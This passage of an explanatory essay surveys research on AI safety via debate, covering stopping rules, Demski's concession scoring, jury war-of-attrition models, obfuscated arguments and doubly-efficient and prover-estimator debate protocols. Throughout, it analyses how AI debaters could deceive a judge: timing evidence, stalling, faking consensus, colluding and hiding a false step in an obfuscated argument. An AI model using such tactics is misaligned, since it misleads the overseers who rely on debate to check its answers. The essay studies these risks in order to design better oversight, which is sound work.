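These calculations require the judge to guess what future rounds will bring. A simpler approach is to choose a tolerable error rate and stop when the evidence is strong enough to meet it. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to do this in the 1940s, originally for quality control in factories, where an inspector tests items one at a time and stops as soon as the results justify accepting or rejecting the batch.

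In a debate, the two hypotheses are that Alice is right and that Bob is right. After each turn, the judge estimates how many times more likely the new evidence would be if Alice were right than if Bob were, and multiplies the running odds in Alice's favour by that number. Let α be the tolerated chance of ruling for Alice when Bob is right, and β the tolerated chance of ruling for Bob when Alice is right. The judge rules for Alice when the odds reach (1 − β)/α and for Bob when they fall to β/(1 − α). If α and β are both 5%, the thresholds are 19 to 1 (0.95/0.05) in Alice's favour and 19 to 1 in Bob's.

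Suppose the odds start even and each turn that favours Alice doubles them. Five such turns in a row raise the odds to 32, which crosses the threshold. A turn that favours Bob halves the odds, so Alice needs five more favourable turns than Bob to win. Doubling the odds is justified if each turn has a two-in-three chance of favouring the true side. In that case, a verdict takes about 14 turns on average and is wrong 3% of the time. With a preset length, the judge would need more than 20 such turns to keep errors below 5%. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than this one.

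*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) applied the test to discussions in which three AI models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. No model has a side to defend. After each round, a judge model scores how closely the answers agree, and the test compares that score with the scores typical of right and wrong answers.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, the discussion nearly always stopped after one round. It used about 4 model calls per question instead of the 15 in a five-round discussion, and accuracy was 97% instead of 99%, which was not a statistically significant difference. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the discussion ran to its eight-round cap 99.5% of the time and took twice as much computation as five fixed rounds. The models agreed just as strongly when they were wrong (an average agreement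 score of 0.95) as when they were right (0.93), which gave the test no basis for stopping. A simple vote with no discussion did about as well on both sets, so stopping early on arithmetic saved model calls only by shortening a discussion that wasn't needed.

Wald's guarantee assumes that observations are independent, given which hypothesis is true. Successive debate rounds aren't independent, because the models have read the earlier ones. In Morandi's simulations, correlation between rounds raised error rates to levels a designer could tolerate, from under 2% to just under 5% when the correlation was moderate and to about 7% when it was stronger.

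### When the debaters choose the evidence

Selection is a much bigger problem than correlation. Suppose a story contains 20 passages that bear on a question, and each has a two-in-three chance of favouring the true answer. If the judge drew passages at random, five in a row for Alice would put the odds at 32 to 1. But Alice picks the passages. She almost certainly has five that support her if she is right, and there is still about an 85% chance that she has at least five if she is wrong. Five supporting quotations should therefore move the odds only to about 1.2 to 1.

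The judge could learn more by waiting, because the right side has about 13 supporting passages on average and the wrong side about seven, and the difference shows when one debater runs out. A skilled debater can also shorten the debate by leading with the one passage that settles the matter. But a run of strong opening quotations looks similar whether the matter is already settled or one side will later run out.

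If Alice is wrong and knows the judge will stop at odds of 19 to 1, she should put her most persuasive evidence first and hope to reach that point before Bob can answer. Michael and colleagues showed debaters the judge's probabilities, which would let Alice see how close she is. If Bob is losing, he has the opposite motive and can raise a new doubt each round to keep the judge listening.

The economists Urgun and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, study a sender, such as a drug company, who wants a regulator's belief in a drug to pass some threshold. Evidence arrives over time, and the sender can blur it and choose when to stop providing it. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the sender does best by leaving the evidence unblurred and persuading only through the choice of when to stop.

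A debater can win more often just by choosing when the debate stops. Suppose the judge starts out 40% sure of Alice's answer and will rule for her at 80%. If all the evidence came out, she would win 40% of the time. If she can stop the debate whenever the judge's belief reaches 80%, and otherwise continue until her case is hopeless, she can win up to 50% of the time. A fifth of those wins would be wrong, even though all the evidence was genuine. A judge who stops at 80% for Alice but requires near-certainty before ruling for Bob would give her the same advantage.

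Letting the listener stop changes what the speaker will say. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2020) gives the example of a salesperson and a buyer who can walk away at any time, where every minute of the pitch takes effort from both. If the buyer expects to learn little, the salesperson tries a quick pitch that could be just enough to tip the decision. Such a pitch isn't worth hearing, so the buyer is right to leave. If the buyer expects a thorough pitch, the salesperson gains nothing by cutting it short, because the buyer waits for the rest. When listening takes little effort, the outcome can be anything from the salesperson's ideal to nearly full disclosure. For debate, this suggests that a high penalty per round might make the arguments worse as well as fewer.

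Stalling works on rational listeners too. *Attention Capture* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2022) shows that a designer can hold someone's attention with messages that either settle the question or leave the listener less certain. Growing uncertainty makes the next message more valuable, so the listener keeps going, even if they would have been better off never starting. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) finds that when the designer also cares about the listener's decision, the best strategy can begin with inconclusive "plot twists" and end with conclusive news. The human consultancies of 2023, with their four rounds of almost no information, look a little like this, though merely unhelpful consultants would have produced the same pattern.

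All of these models have only one interested party, whereas in a debate, Bob can tell the judge that Alice is stalling. *The War of Information* models a political campaign with two opposed parties, and *Information Gatekeepers* has two adversaries who buy public evidence to influence a decision maker. But in both, the parties decide when to stop providing evidence. In a laboratory test of the second model, people erred in 15% of their choices, more often by buying too much evidence than too little. The model predicts that when evidence becomes more expensive for one side, that side will buy less and its opponent will buy more. A debate judge could face a similar imbalance if refuting a false claim takes more work than making it.

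The economic models also generally assume that listeners draw the correct conclusion from whatever they see. Human and AI judges often don't, which gives debaters more ways to influence when the judge stops the debate.

### Protecting the judge from stopping too soon

As a remedy, Michael and colleagues suggest making the judge wait at least one more round after the first, and after any change in which answer the judge prefers. These rules would have applied to a third of the mistakes in their human debates, but the researchers proposed them afterwards and didn't test them, so it is unclear how many verdicts would have changed. A debater who knows the rules could also save a misleading argument for the first round in which the judge may stop.

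A guaranteed reply would protect the losing side more directly. The judge would announce a provisional verdict, and the debater about to lose would get one more turn before it became final. If that reply changed the judge's mind, the other debater would get the same right. Alice then couldn't win on the passport objection before Bob had a chance to mention the expedited service. The last-word problem would remain, because Bob's reply could be false. The debate would also still need a cap in case every reply changed the verdict. This rule is also untested in these experiments.

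A threshold of 19 to 1 makes sense only if a judge who reports 95% confidence is right 95% of the time. In the human debates of 2023, judges who reported at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time, or odds of about 7 to 1. A designer could measure this gap on questions with known answers and require higher reported confidence before letting the judge stop. Morandi ran a check of this kind on 40 questions from each set and found that agreement scores were useless for MMLU.

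A designer could also train a model to decide when to stop. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) does this for discussions between copies of a small Llama model, and trains the same moderator to choose the final answer. Letting the moderator decide when to stop beat three fixed rounds by 2 to 10 points on all five benchmarks, with the moderator choosing the answer in both cases. When a majority vote replaced the moderator's final answer, accuracy fell by roughly 4 to 6 points, so the benefit of stopping at the right time depended partly on how the system then chose its answer.

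Both of these tests used models that had no side to defend. Morandi points out that an agent could exploit the stopping rule by making a wrong answer look like a consensus, but didn't test for this. Training debaters to win would make it more likely, since they would be rewarded for whatever made the judge confident enough to stop. A check done before training could then be out of date, so the designer would have to repeat it on debates between the trained models.

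## Ending when a debater concedes

Alice usually knows before the judge does whether she can answer the point about the two-week passport service. If debaters conceded whenever they ran out of good replies, the debate would last only as long as there was something worth saying. But a debater who is rewarded only for winning has no reason to concede.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay by Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a scoring scheme meant to make conceding the better choice (listed in MIRI, 2021). Demski wanted a case for debate that didn't depend on factored cognition, the idea of splitting a hard question into smaller ones that a person can answer.

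### Scoring every turn

One debater opens with a proposal, and the two then alternate. After each turn the debate ends with some probability, and it also ends when neither side has more to say. The judge scores each turn immediately, assuming nobody will refute it later. A turn that seems to refute the previous argument decisively earns one point, and the debater who made that argument loses two. A concession or an unconvincing reply earns nothing.

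In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill they found. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person might have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and recommends taking donuts to work until the money runs out. The judge is convinced, so the second AI gains one point and the first loses two. The first AI replies that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. This convinces the judge, so the first AI gains one point and the second loses two. The second AI then concedes.

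Each AI finishes with −1. If the second AI had conceded at the start, both would have finished with 0. Every refutation lowers the debaters' combined score by one point, so a debater who expects the opponent to answer an objection does better not to raise it.

The points also accumulate, which changes the incentives of a debater who has already lied. When the judge gives one verdict at the end, a liar who is behind has to try to refute every honest argument, however slim the chance of success. Under Demski's scoring, nothing Alice does next can recover the points she has lost, so she has as much reason to be honest on her next turn as she had on her first.

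The scheme assumes that bad arguments have flaws that somebody can explain. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, had conjectured that whenever an outcome would violate a person's values, it is possible to explain why to that person. A judge who reliably received such explanations would then never approve a terrible plan. But just training a model to object wouldn't reliably produce them, because the model would learn to make clever objections to almost anything. Demski therefore extends the conjecture to objections, replies to objections, and so on. The support for this is mostly conceptual, since it is hard to say what would make an argument bad if nobody could explain the problem. Demski considers Armstrong's original conjecture neither clearly true nor clearly false.

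Commenters on the essay had several doubts. A judge might understand the description of a flaw without seeing that it applies to the argument. The explanations might also keep getting longer. If the first argument takes ten minutes and each reply takes twice as long as the argument before it, the tenth argument takes about 85 hours. Another commenter imagined a person with a popular-science grasp of quantum mechanics who has two superintelligent tutors and a week to prepare for a mathematical test. One tutor wants the person to do well, the other wants the person to do badly, and the person doesn't know which is which. The commenter expected a poor score, because well-chosen half-truths would ruin the person's fragile understanding even with an honest tutor present.

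In the complexity argument, extra turns let a faultless judge settle harder questions. Demski's judge makes mistakes, and extra turns give the judge a chance to notice them. For example, someone planning a delivery route might approve any route that an AI describes as "peaceful" or "democratic", without checking the distances, until an opponent responds. The judge can weigh each claim on its merits without assuming that one of the debaters is honest. But Demski claims less for the method, mainly that it could handle questions whose answers a person can check once somebody has found them, such as a short route. For harder questions, Demski suggests first training debaters with an unaided judge, then freezing them and letting the judge consult them while training the next generation.

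### Why a refuted claim costs two points

Suppose Bob has just mentioned the expedited passport service and Alice has no honest reply. She can concede and score 0, or she can tell the plausible lie that the service has closed for the summer. If she lies, the judge believes her and she gains a point. Let p be the probability that the debate ends there, and suppose that Bob exposes the lie if it continues.

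If a refuted claim cost one point, Alice's expected score from lying would be

1 − (1 − p) = p.

This is positive for any p above zero, so she should lie. At worst she breaks even, and at best she gets the last word. With a penalty of two points, her expected score is

1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1.

| Chance that the debate ends after the lie | Expected score, penalty of 1 | Expected score, penalty of 2 |
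|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

At p = 0.1, Alice loses 0.8 points on average by lying, so she should concede. Once p exceeds 0.5, she gains points on average by lying. If everyone knows a turn is the last, p is 1 and any convincing lie earns a full point, so the scheme ends the debate at random rather than at a preset limit.

The penalty doesn't have to be exactly two. If Bob caught every lie, any penalty larger than 1/(1 − p) would be enough, which is only 1.11 when p is 0.1. A penalty of two leaves a margin for the lies Bob misses. With p = 0.1, lying then loses points as long as Bob exposes at least 56% of Alice's lies.

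If both debaters are honest and skilled, the first makes a good proposal and the second concedes immediately. Demski points out that this is awkward for training. Debaters who concede immediately get little practice at exposing lies, the skill that keeps the other side honest. A developer also can't tell from a quick concession whether the proposal was good or the second debater conceded to avoid the risk of objecting.

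Demski's scoring might make training easier in one respect. If a developer could look inside a model and detect when it was working out how to mislead the judge, they could penalise this in both debaters, since neither is supposed to lie. In a zero-sum debate where one side has to defend the worse answer, the same penalty might stop that side from arguing at all. The advantage disappears if the rules force the second debater to offer a rival answer when the first has already given the best one. It is also smaller compared with the 2018 game, which lets both debaters give the same answer.

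Demski didn't test any of this, and the essay offers no training method that would reliably lead to honest play.

### The temptation to spare the opponent

Vojtěch Kovařík, whose analysis of debate Demski quotes, had concluded that the rewards must be zero-sum. Suppose Bob notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in Alice's proposal. Pointing it out would raise his chance of winning by 5% but also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Bob should speak up if confusion leads to a draw, but say nothing if the designer makes both debaters lose when the judge is confused, perhaps to encourage clear arguments. More generally, Kovařík argues that once the total reward can vary, a debater has to choose between exposing the opponent's flaws and protecting the shared total.

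Demski agreed that a penalty for confusing debates would discourage honest objections, but the scheme has no such penalty. An objection that leaves the judge confused earns 0, the same as silence, so Bob in Kovařík's example might as well object.

The general point is harder to answer. If a debater can always find some reply that convinces the judge, true or false, Demski's game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player can gain one point by making the other lose two. After four refutations in a row, Alice and Bob would each be two points down, whereas they would be at zero if both had kept quiet. Unlike the prisoners, they take turns and can leave the game by conceding. A debater who doesn't know whether the opponent is honest has good reason to leave early.

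One commenter raised the standard objection that rewards of this kind invite collusion. Demski thought this treated the training process too much like a pair of scheming people. A developer can train a debater using only the judge's scores for each statement and the one after it, so a bargain that paid off ten turns later would get no reinforcement. A model might still develop its own goals and collude to achieve them, a problem Demski left to other safety methods.

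Short-sighted training may well prevent long-term bargains, but Bob still has reason to avoid provoking a false rebuttal, because the rebuttal is the next statement and the loss it causes him counts in full.

### When false replies never run out

In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked why the scheme needed to depart from zero-sum rewards. If every false argument has an honest refutation, and the liar eventually meets an honest argument that has no convincing reply, the honest debater gets the last word and wins any debate long enough to reach that point. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, even if the debate ends with an ordinary verdict. A losing debater may keep arguing in the hope of a mistake, but that doesn't change who wins.

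Demski worried about debates in which the liar always has another convincing reply. The judge's opinion then swings back and forth, and whoever speaks last wins. A debater who has run out of honest arguments can either concede and lose, or keep lying and have a roughly even chance of winning. Scoring each turn with a gain of one and a loss of one doesn't solve this, because at worst the gain and loss from a lie cancel out.

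Shah answered that no scoring rule can solve the problem. Within the game, debaters can tell honest arguments from dishonest ones only because honest ones sometimes leave the opponent with nothing to say. If every statement has a convincing reply, that difference vanishes, and for any honest strategy there is a dishonest one that scores just as well. Shah expected that in such debates, either the second debater would concede after the first one spoke, or the two would argue until time ran out and the last speaker would win.

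The two-point penalty makes an early concession to a lie more likely. Suppose Alice opens with a lie that Bob can refute, and there is a chance c that she would answer his refutation with another convincing lie. Leaving aside the chance that the debate ends first, Bob expects to score 1 − 2c by speaking up. If c is above one half, he does better to concede, which leaves Alice's lie unchallenged. With a win-or-lose verdict, Bob would still have tried to refute it. Raising the penalty would discourage liars further, but it would also lead more critics to concede. With a penalty of five points, Bob should concede whenever c is above 20%. Demski accepted that this was a serious problem, and that keeping c below one half in every case was a demanding requirement.

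Demski later added a note saying the essay gave little reason to prefer the new scoring. The scoring is only needed if liars can find a convincing reply to almost anything. In that case, Shah is right that debaters who play perfectly have no special reason to be honest. Any remaining argument for it has to be about debaters who are still learning and may find it hard to come up with good lies, even if such lies exist. But if lies are hard to find, a dishonest debater will run out of them anyway, and the extra penalty adds little. Demski concluded that the scoring would be useful only in a "pretty weird" situation.

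Demski still thought training might settle into honesty even if perfect play would not. A model that had learned to argue honestly would lose if it began telling clumsy lies, so to become dishonest it would have to learn to lie well in a single training step. Demski offered this as the best version of the argument, but admitted that it would be hard to gain confidence in its assumptions and became somewhat less convinced by debate in general.

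Shah's favourable case also depends on arguments finishing before the debate ends, and a random ending would cut many of them short, as it would in the addition debate. Demski's scoring has an advantage here because it penalises a lie as soon as the opponent exposes it. When the judge gives a single verdict at the end, an honest debater may need the whole chain of replies.

A debater can also stop an argument from finishing by refusing to engage with it. In another of Demski's examples, one debater says that 2 + 2 is 4 and breaks the sum into simple steps. The other says that it is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When asked which of the first debater's steps is wrong, the second claims not to know and asks which step of its own argument is wrong. If the first debater disputes that 2 + 3 is 6, the second can say that 2 + 4 is 7, and so on until the debate ends. Shah had assumed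 rules that require each debater to dispute a particular claim in the other's argument. Without such a rule, an honest argument can go unchecked even if it is short and easy to check.

### Jurors who argue until one gives in

Even if a debater concedes, the judge has to decide whether the concession is a sign that the other side is right or only that the debater who conceded was less willing to go on.

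Economists have studied ending by concession with a model of a two-person jury. In *A Conversational War of Attrition* (Meyer-ter-Vehn, Smith and Bognar, 2017), each juror has private evidence about whether a defendant is guilty. The jurors take turns proposing a verdict until one agrees with the other, and each round of delay makes both worse off. One juror is a hawk, who minds acquitting the guilty more than convicting the innocent, and the other is a dove, who has the opposite bias.

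The bias is a number β between 0 and 1. The hawk assigns a loss of 1 + β to a wrongful acquittal and 1 − β to a wrongful conviction, and the dove does the reverse. If β is 0.2 for both, the hawk would convict when the probability of guilt is above 40% and the dove only when it is above 60%. If they pooled their evidence, they would disagree only about defendants whose probability of guilt is between 40% and 60%.

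In the model, jurors share their evidence indirectly, by refusing to concede. Jurors with weak evidence concede first, so each refusal suggests that the juror's evidence is stronger than it seemed. The model is meant to represent a real discussion, in which explaining detailed evidence takes time.

When the jurors have little bias or strongly dislike delay, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues call the debate ambivalent. A juror who holds out also worries about winning, because the other juror might have strong evidence for the opposite verdict. A juror who eventually concedes agrees with the verdict. When the jurors are strongly biased or don't much mind delay, the debate becomes intransigent. Each juror wants to outlast any opponent who is about to give in, and one who concedes still thinks the verdict is wrong.

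Burdensome delay makes a concession more sincere, because holding out is informative only if it is burdensome enough to deter jurors with weak evidence. When another round is almost no burden, those jurors hold out too, and each refusal to concede reveals very little. In the model, a long debate is therefore a sign of intransigence.

Refusing to concede doesn't prove that a debater believes its position. Jurors who have little bias and lose little by waiting sometimes play devil's advocate, arguing for a verdict they would reject if they had to decide alone at that moment. Agreeing would end the case, while holding out for another round lets them learn more about the other juror's evidence and concede later.

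The model also has equilibria in which one juror gives in by a certain round because the other never will. These resemble the debates Shah described, where the second debater concedes to whatever the first one says. Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues show that these equilibria are unstable when the jurors are equally patient and not very biased. If a juror who was supposed to give in holds out instead, the other has to conclude that this juror's evidence is strong.

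That reasoning depends on both jurors caring about the right verdict. The model excludes jurors with a bias of 1 or more, who would acquit a defendant they knew to be guilty, and Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues note that such a juror would always be intransigent. An AI debater rewarded only for winning is in the same position. If extra turns carry no penalty, it has no reason to concede, and if they do, its concession shows only that winning no longer seemed worth the penalty.

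Demski's penalty falls on a debater whose claim the opponent refutes. This makes it more selective than a penalty for each turn, which would fall equally on a liar who is stalling and an honest debater with a long explanation. If true claims are harder to refute than false ones, Demski's penalty gives liars more reason to stop than it gives honest debaters. But if both are equally easy to refute, the winner is again whoever is willing to continue longer.

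Speaking order can still matter when debaters decide when to stop. *The Order of Move in a Conversational War of Attrition* explores the jury model by computer and finds cases where swapping the first speaker reverses the verdict. With a fixed end, the juror who proposes last has the advantage if bias outweighs impatience, and the juror who proposes first has it if impatience outweighs bias. Without a fixed end, the first to propose always has the advantage. Replacing a preset limit with a concession rule may therefore shift the advantage from the debater who speaks last to the one who speaks first.

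Whether a concession rule also needs a deadline depends on how much the jurors' interests conflict. In a companion paper, the same economists found that for unbiased and equally patient jurors, any fixed deadline makes the outcome worse on balance, because it interrupts a discussion that both jurors would have ended at a sensible point anyway. When interests conflict, deadlines that force an early agreement generally help, because they prevent a long stand-off. Debaters rewarded for winning have completely opposed interests, so a concession rule for them probably needs a cap on the number of turns.

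## Ending at the first disputed step and checking it

A debater who won't concede can still be made to argue about a single step. In most theoretical versions of debate, the opponent challenges a step, the judge checks only that step, and whoever is right about it wins the debate.

The judge then never has to weigh two long arguments against each other. In the addition debate, Bob's challenges led the judge to a sum of two numbers, and the judge could ignore the other 1,022. Bob also gains nothing by ending the debate at a sound step, because the verdict depends on that step. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They noted that this works perfectly when a simple operation like addition combines the evidence, but weren't sure it works in general.

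### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues adopted the rule because free-form debates had gone badly. Their debaters argued about problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. But the debates didn't work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them, because the dishonest debater could steer away from the weak parts of the argument.

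Limiting each round to one claim made it harder to change the subject, but the dishonest debater could still shift the meaning of words. An argument could be at most 250 characters long, which left many claims ambiguous. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it includes the air, the displacement stays the same. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the step being challenged.

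Barnes and colleagues illustrate their remedy with a debate about prime numbers. There are eight primes up to 20, but the dishonest debater says there are nine. The dispute narrows to the claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The dishonest debater says that three of them are no greater than 5 and two are "between 5 and 10", which counts 5 twice. The dishonest debater can then say that "between" includes 5 if the honest debater disputes the second figure, or that it excludes 5 if the honest debater says the ranges overlap.

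Under cross-examination, the honest debater can question a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the honest debater will attack. In the example, it answers that "between 5 and 10" means greater than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the honest debater challenges the claim that there are two. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have challenged the addition instead. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

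Cross-examination takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes. Because people can't be copied as AI systems easily can, Barnes and colleagues proposed teams of two for human debaters, in which one partner leaves the room and later answers questions without having seen the rest of the argument. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. But it also gives debaters a reason to be unpredictable to their opponents while coordinating with their own copies. The researchers suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium, which could make training unstable.

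### Obfuscated arguments

Even if every step is clear, the honest debater has to know which one is wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument in which neither debater can tell which step is wrong.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a very large number is prime. It is the product of two large primes, and both debaters can run a quick test that shows it isn't prime. Alice still argues that it has no factor below some number X and no factor above X. At least one of these claims must be false. But if Bob could always tell which, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, and no known method can factor such numbers efficiently on an ordinary computer.

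Alice can use a general recipe to build such an argument for a false claim F. She picks a statement A that both debaters consider 50% likely to be true, then asserts A and asserts that if A is true, F is true. If A is false, her first assertion is false, and if A is true, her second is false, because F is false. Exactly one of the two is therefore false, and Bob can only guess which. Alice can split each assertion again in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false, and Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

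A longer debate doesn't help, because each extra exchange halves Bob's chance of finding the error. Stopping sooner would leave the judge with a broad claim that is too hard to check.

The judge also cannot reject every long argument in which the opponent suspects a hidden flaw. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can always say that one of the steps is probably wrong. Barnes and Christiano found that they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and they saw no easy way to tell these arguments from honest ones.

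Researchers concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if, were its conclusion false, checking steps at random would probably expose a flaw. This could be because the argument is short, or because it is robust, meaning that only many flaws together could make its conclusion false. Later protocols have tried both approaches.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require Alice to write out every step in a form people could check. Bob can then check each step with little more work than Alice needed to solve the problem. They call the method doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge need only modest computing power. One of their examples is a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Having lawyers read every contract a model writes in training would be too expensive,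 but a lawyer could rule on one disputed sentence.

In the simplest version, every step has a definite right answer. Alice writes out her steps, Bob names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks it.

A more elaborate version allows for disagreement between people. At each step, Alice estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would answer yes to that step's question. The debaters then generate a random number together, so that neither controls it, and use it to pick yes with the probability Alice stated, and no otherwise. The argument continues from that answer. Bob may abort at any step. If he does, the judge samples real human judgments on that step, and Alice wins if her estimate is close enough to the result. If Bob never aborts, Alice's output stands.

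Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and she must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. She excludes one study, estimating that 75% of people would call it flawed, and Bob aborts the debate at that step. The judge then asks human raters only whether that study is flawed. If roughly 75% of them say it is, Alice wins, however many other decisions went into the review.

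Under these rules, the honest side can win at least 60% of the time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority result would raise this to about 98%. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

The guarantee requires that small errors in the estimates don't add up to a large error in the conclusion. More precisely, if the probability of a yes changes by a small amount at every step, the probability of the final result may change by at most K times that amount. Averaging the answers to a survey meets this condition with a small K, but checking whether the number of yes answers is odd or even does not, because changing one answer reverses the result.

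The number of human judgments grows with the square of K. Even when K is 1, the published rules require about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, because they test Alice's estimate to within a sixth of a percentage point. The theorem is useful for showing how the number of judgments grows, but a practical version would have to accept much rougher estimates.

A more basic limitation is that Alice must be able to write out the whole argument, and an AI system's own reasoning may be far shorter than any version people could check. Human raters also settle disputes only during training. Once the model is in use, the developer trusts Alice's output unless Bob objects, so Bob's silence is reassuring only to the extent that he can find mistakes.

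### Putting probabilities on the sub-claims

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to avoid writing everything out. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, but doesn't have to say which one is false. Alice then picks a sub-claim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues from that sub-claim until it reaches one that a person can judge.

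Suppose Alice's claim depends on ten sub-claims, and one is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error and on whether she gets its direction right. If she picks a sub-claim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average she gains nothing, so Bob can reject her claim without finding the flaw.

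But a dishonest Bob could give the same answer when all ten sub-claims are true. He would be completely wrong about the main claim but only 10 percentage points off on each sub-claim, so Alice would earn little by exposing him. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require Alice's argument to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the sub-claims cause an error of at most ρ × ε in the probability of the main claim. A claim that needs all ten of its sub-claims has a ρ of 10. The lower ρ is, the harder it is for Bob to hide a large error among small ones. The available rewards also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that an honest Alice gains more when she catches Bob than she lost in earlier rounds.

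Bob's defence against lies doesn't depend on stability, so a false argument can't win by being unstable. But if Alice can support a true claim only with an unstable argument, she may lose even though both debaters know she is right. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of unstable arguments, since one bad step can ruin the whole proof. The researchers suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and this form of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

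The theorem originally defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one sub-claim given the answers to others), when it should have used the separate probability of each sub-claim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

Even the corrected guarantee holds only on average across many questions, so Alice could still win with a false answer to some of them. It also assumes that Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then learns the best response, which game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. To approximate this, the researchers recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice. Their proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but the procedure it uses to construct him needs the correct answers, so nobody could run it. The bound on Bob's computing power is also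 multiplied by 8 for every sub-claim in a split, which makes a factor of 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

### Letting the opponent reject fragile arguments

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, proposed a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Alice begins by answering the question, and each round then has these steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and says which are true. A rule that everyone accepted in advance, such as a majority vote, combines her answers. If the result doesn't match the answer she is defending, she loses.
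2. Bob checks how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If he shows that the sensitivity is above a set limit, ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities that he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the next round is about that sub-claim.

After d rounds, a person judges the one remaining claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

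Suppose the question is whether most of the sound research in a field supports some statistical assumption. There are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them are sound and support it. If the true number is below 50, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66. Bob can then pick one of the 66 at random and have about a 1 in 4 chance of catching a lie, even if he doesn't know which papers are bad.

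If Alice had said that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single false entry could reverse the majority, and Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Under the new rules he doesn't have to look. If he points out that the conclusion depends on every one of the 50 papers, Alice loses, even if all 50 are sound. Li and colleagues consider this a reasonable restriction when the evidence rests on fuzzy human judgment.

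Sensitivity has an exact definition that also covers rules other than majority voting. A group of sub-claims is critical if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would change her conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every critical group add up to at least 1. The sensitivity, also called fractional block sensitivity, is the smallest total weight that achieves this. It is the same quantity as the stability in prover-estimator debate.

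With 66 supporting papers, every critical group contains at least 17 of them, so Bob can give each supporting paper a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, each one is a critical group by itself, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50.

Bob picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she got wrong must form a critical group, because correcting them would change the conclusion. Their combined weight is therefore at least 1, and the total weight is at most ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. If he does, Alice has to defend it in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. Over d rounds, the chance of catching her is at least 1/ρ^d.

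With a sensitivity of 4 and a depth of 3, a single run catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/64. The chance of missing it in n runs is at most (63/64)^n, so 293 runs are enough for a 99% chance of catching it. The number of runs depends heavily on both sensitivity and depth:

| Sensitivity limit (ρ) | Runs for 99%, depth 1 | Runs for 99%, depth 3 | Runs for 99%, depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
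| 2 | 7 | 35 | 146 |
| 4 | 17 | 293 | 4,714 |
| 10 | 44 | 4,603 | 460,515 |

Each run needs at most one human judgment. If Alice split every claim into 99 parts, an argument of depth 3 would end in 970,299 separate claims, so 293 judgments would be far less work than judging them all. But the number of judgments still grows exponentially with depth, and would quickly become impractical for an argument that takes many levels to reach something a person can judge.

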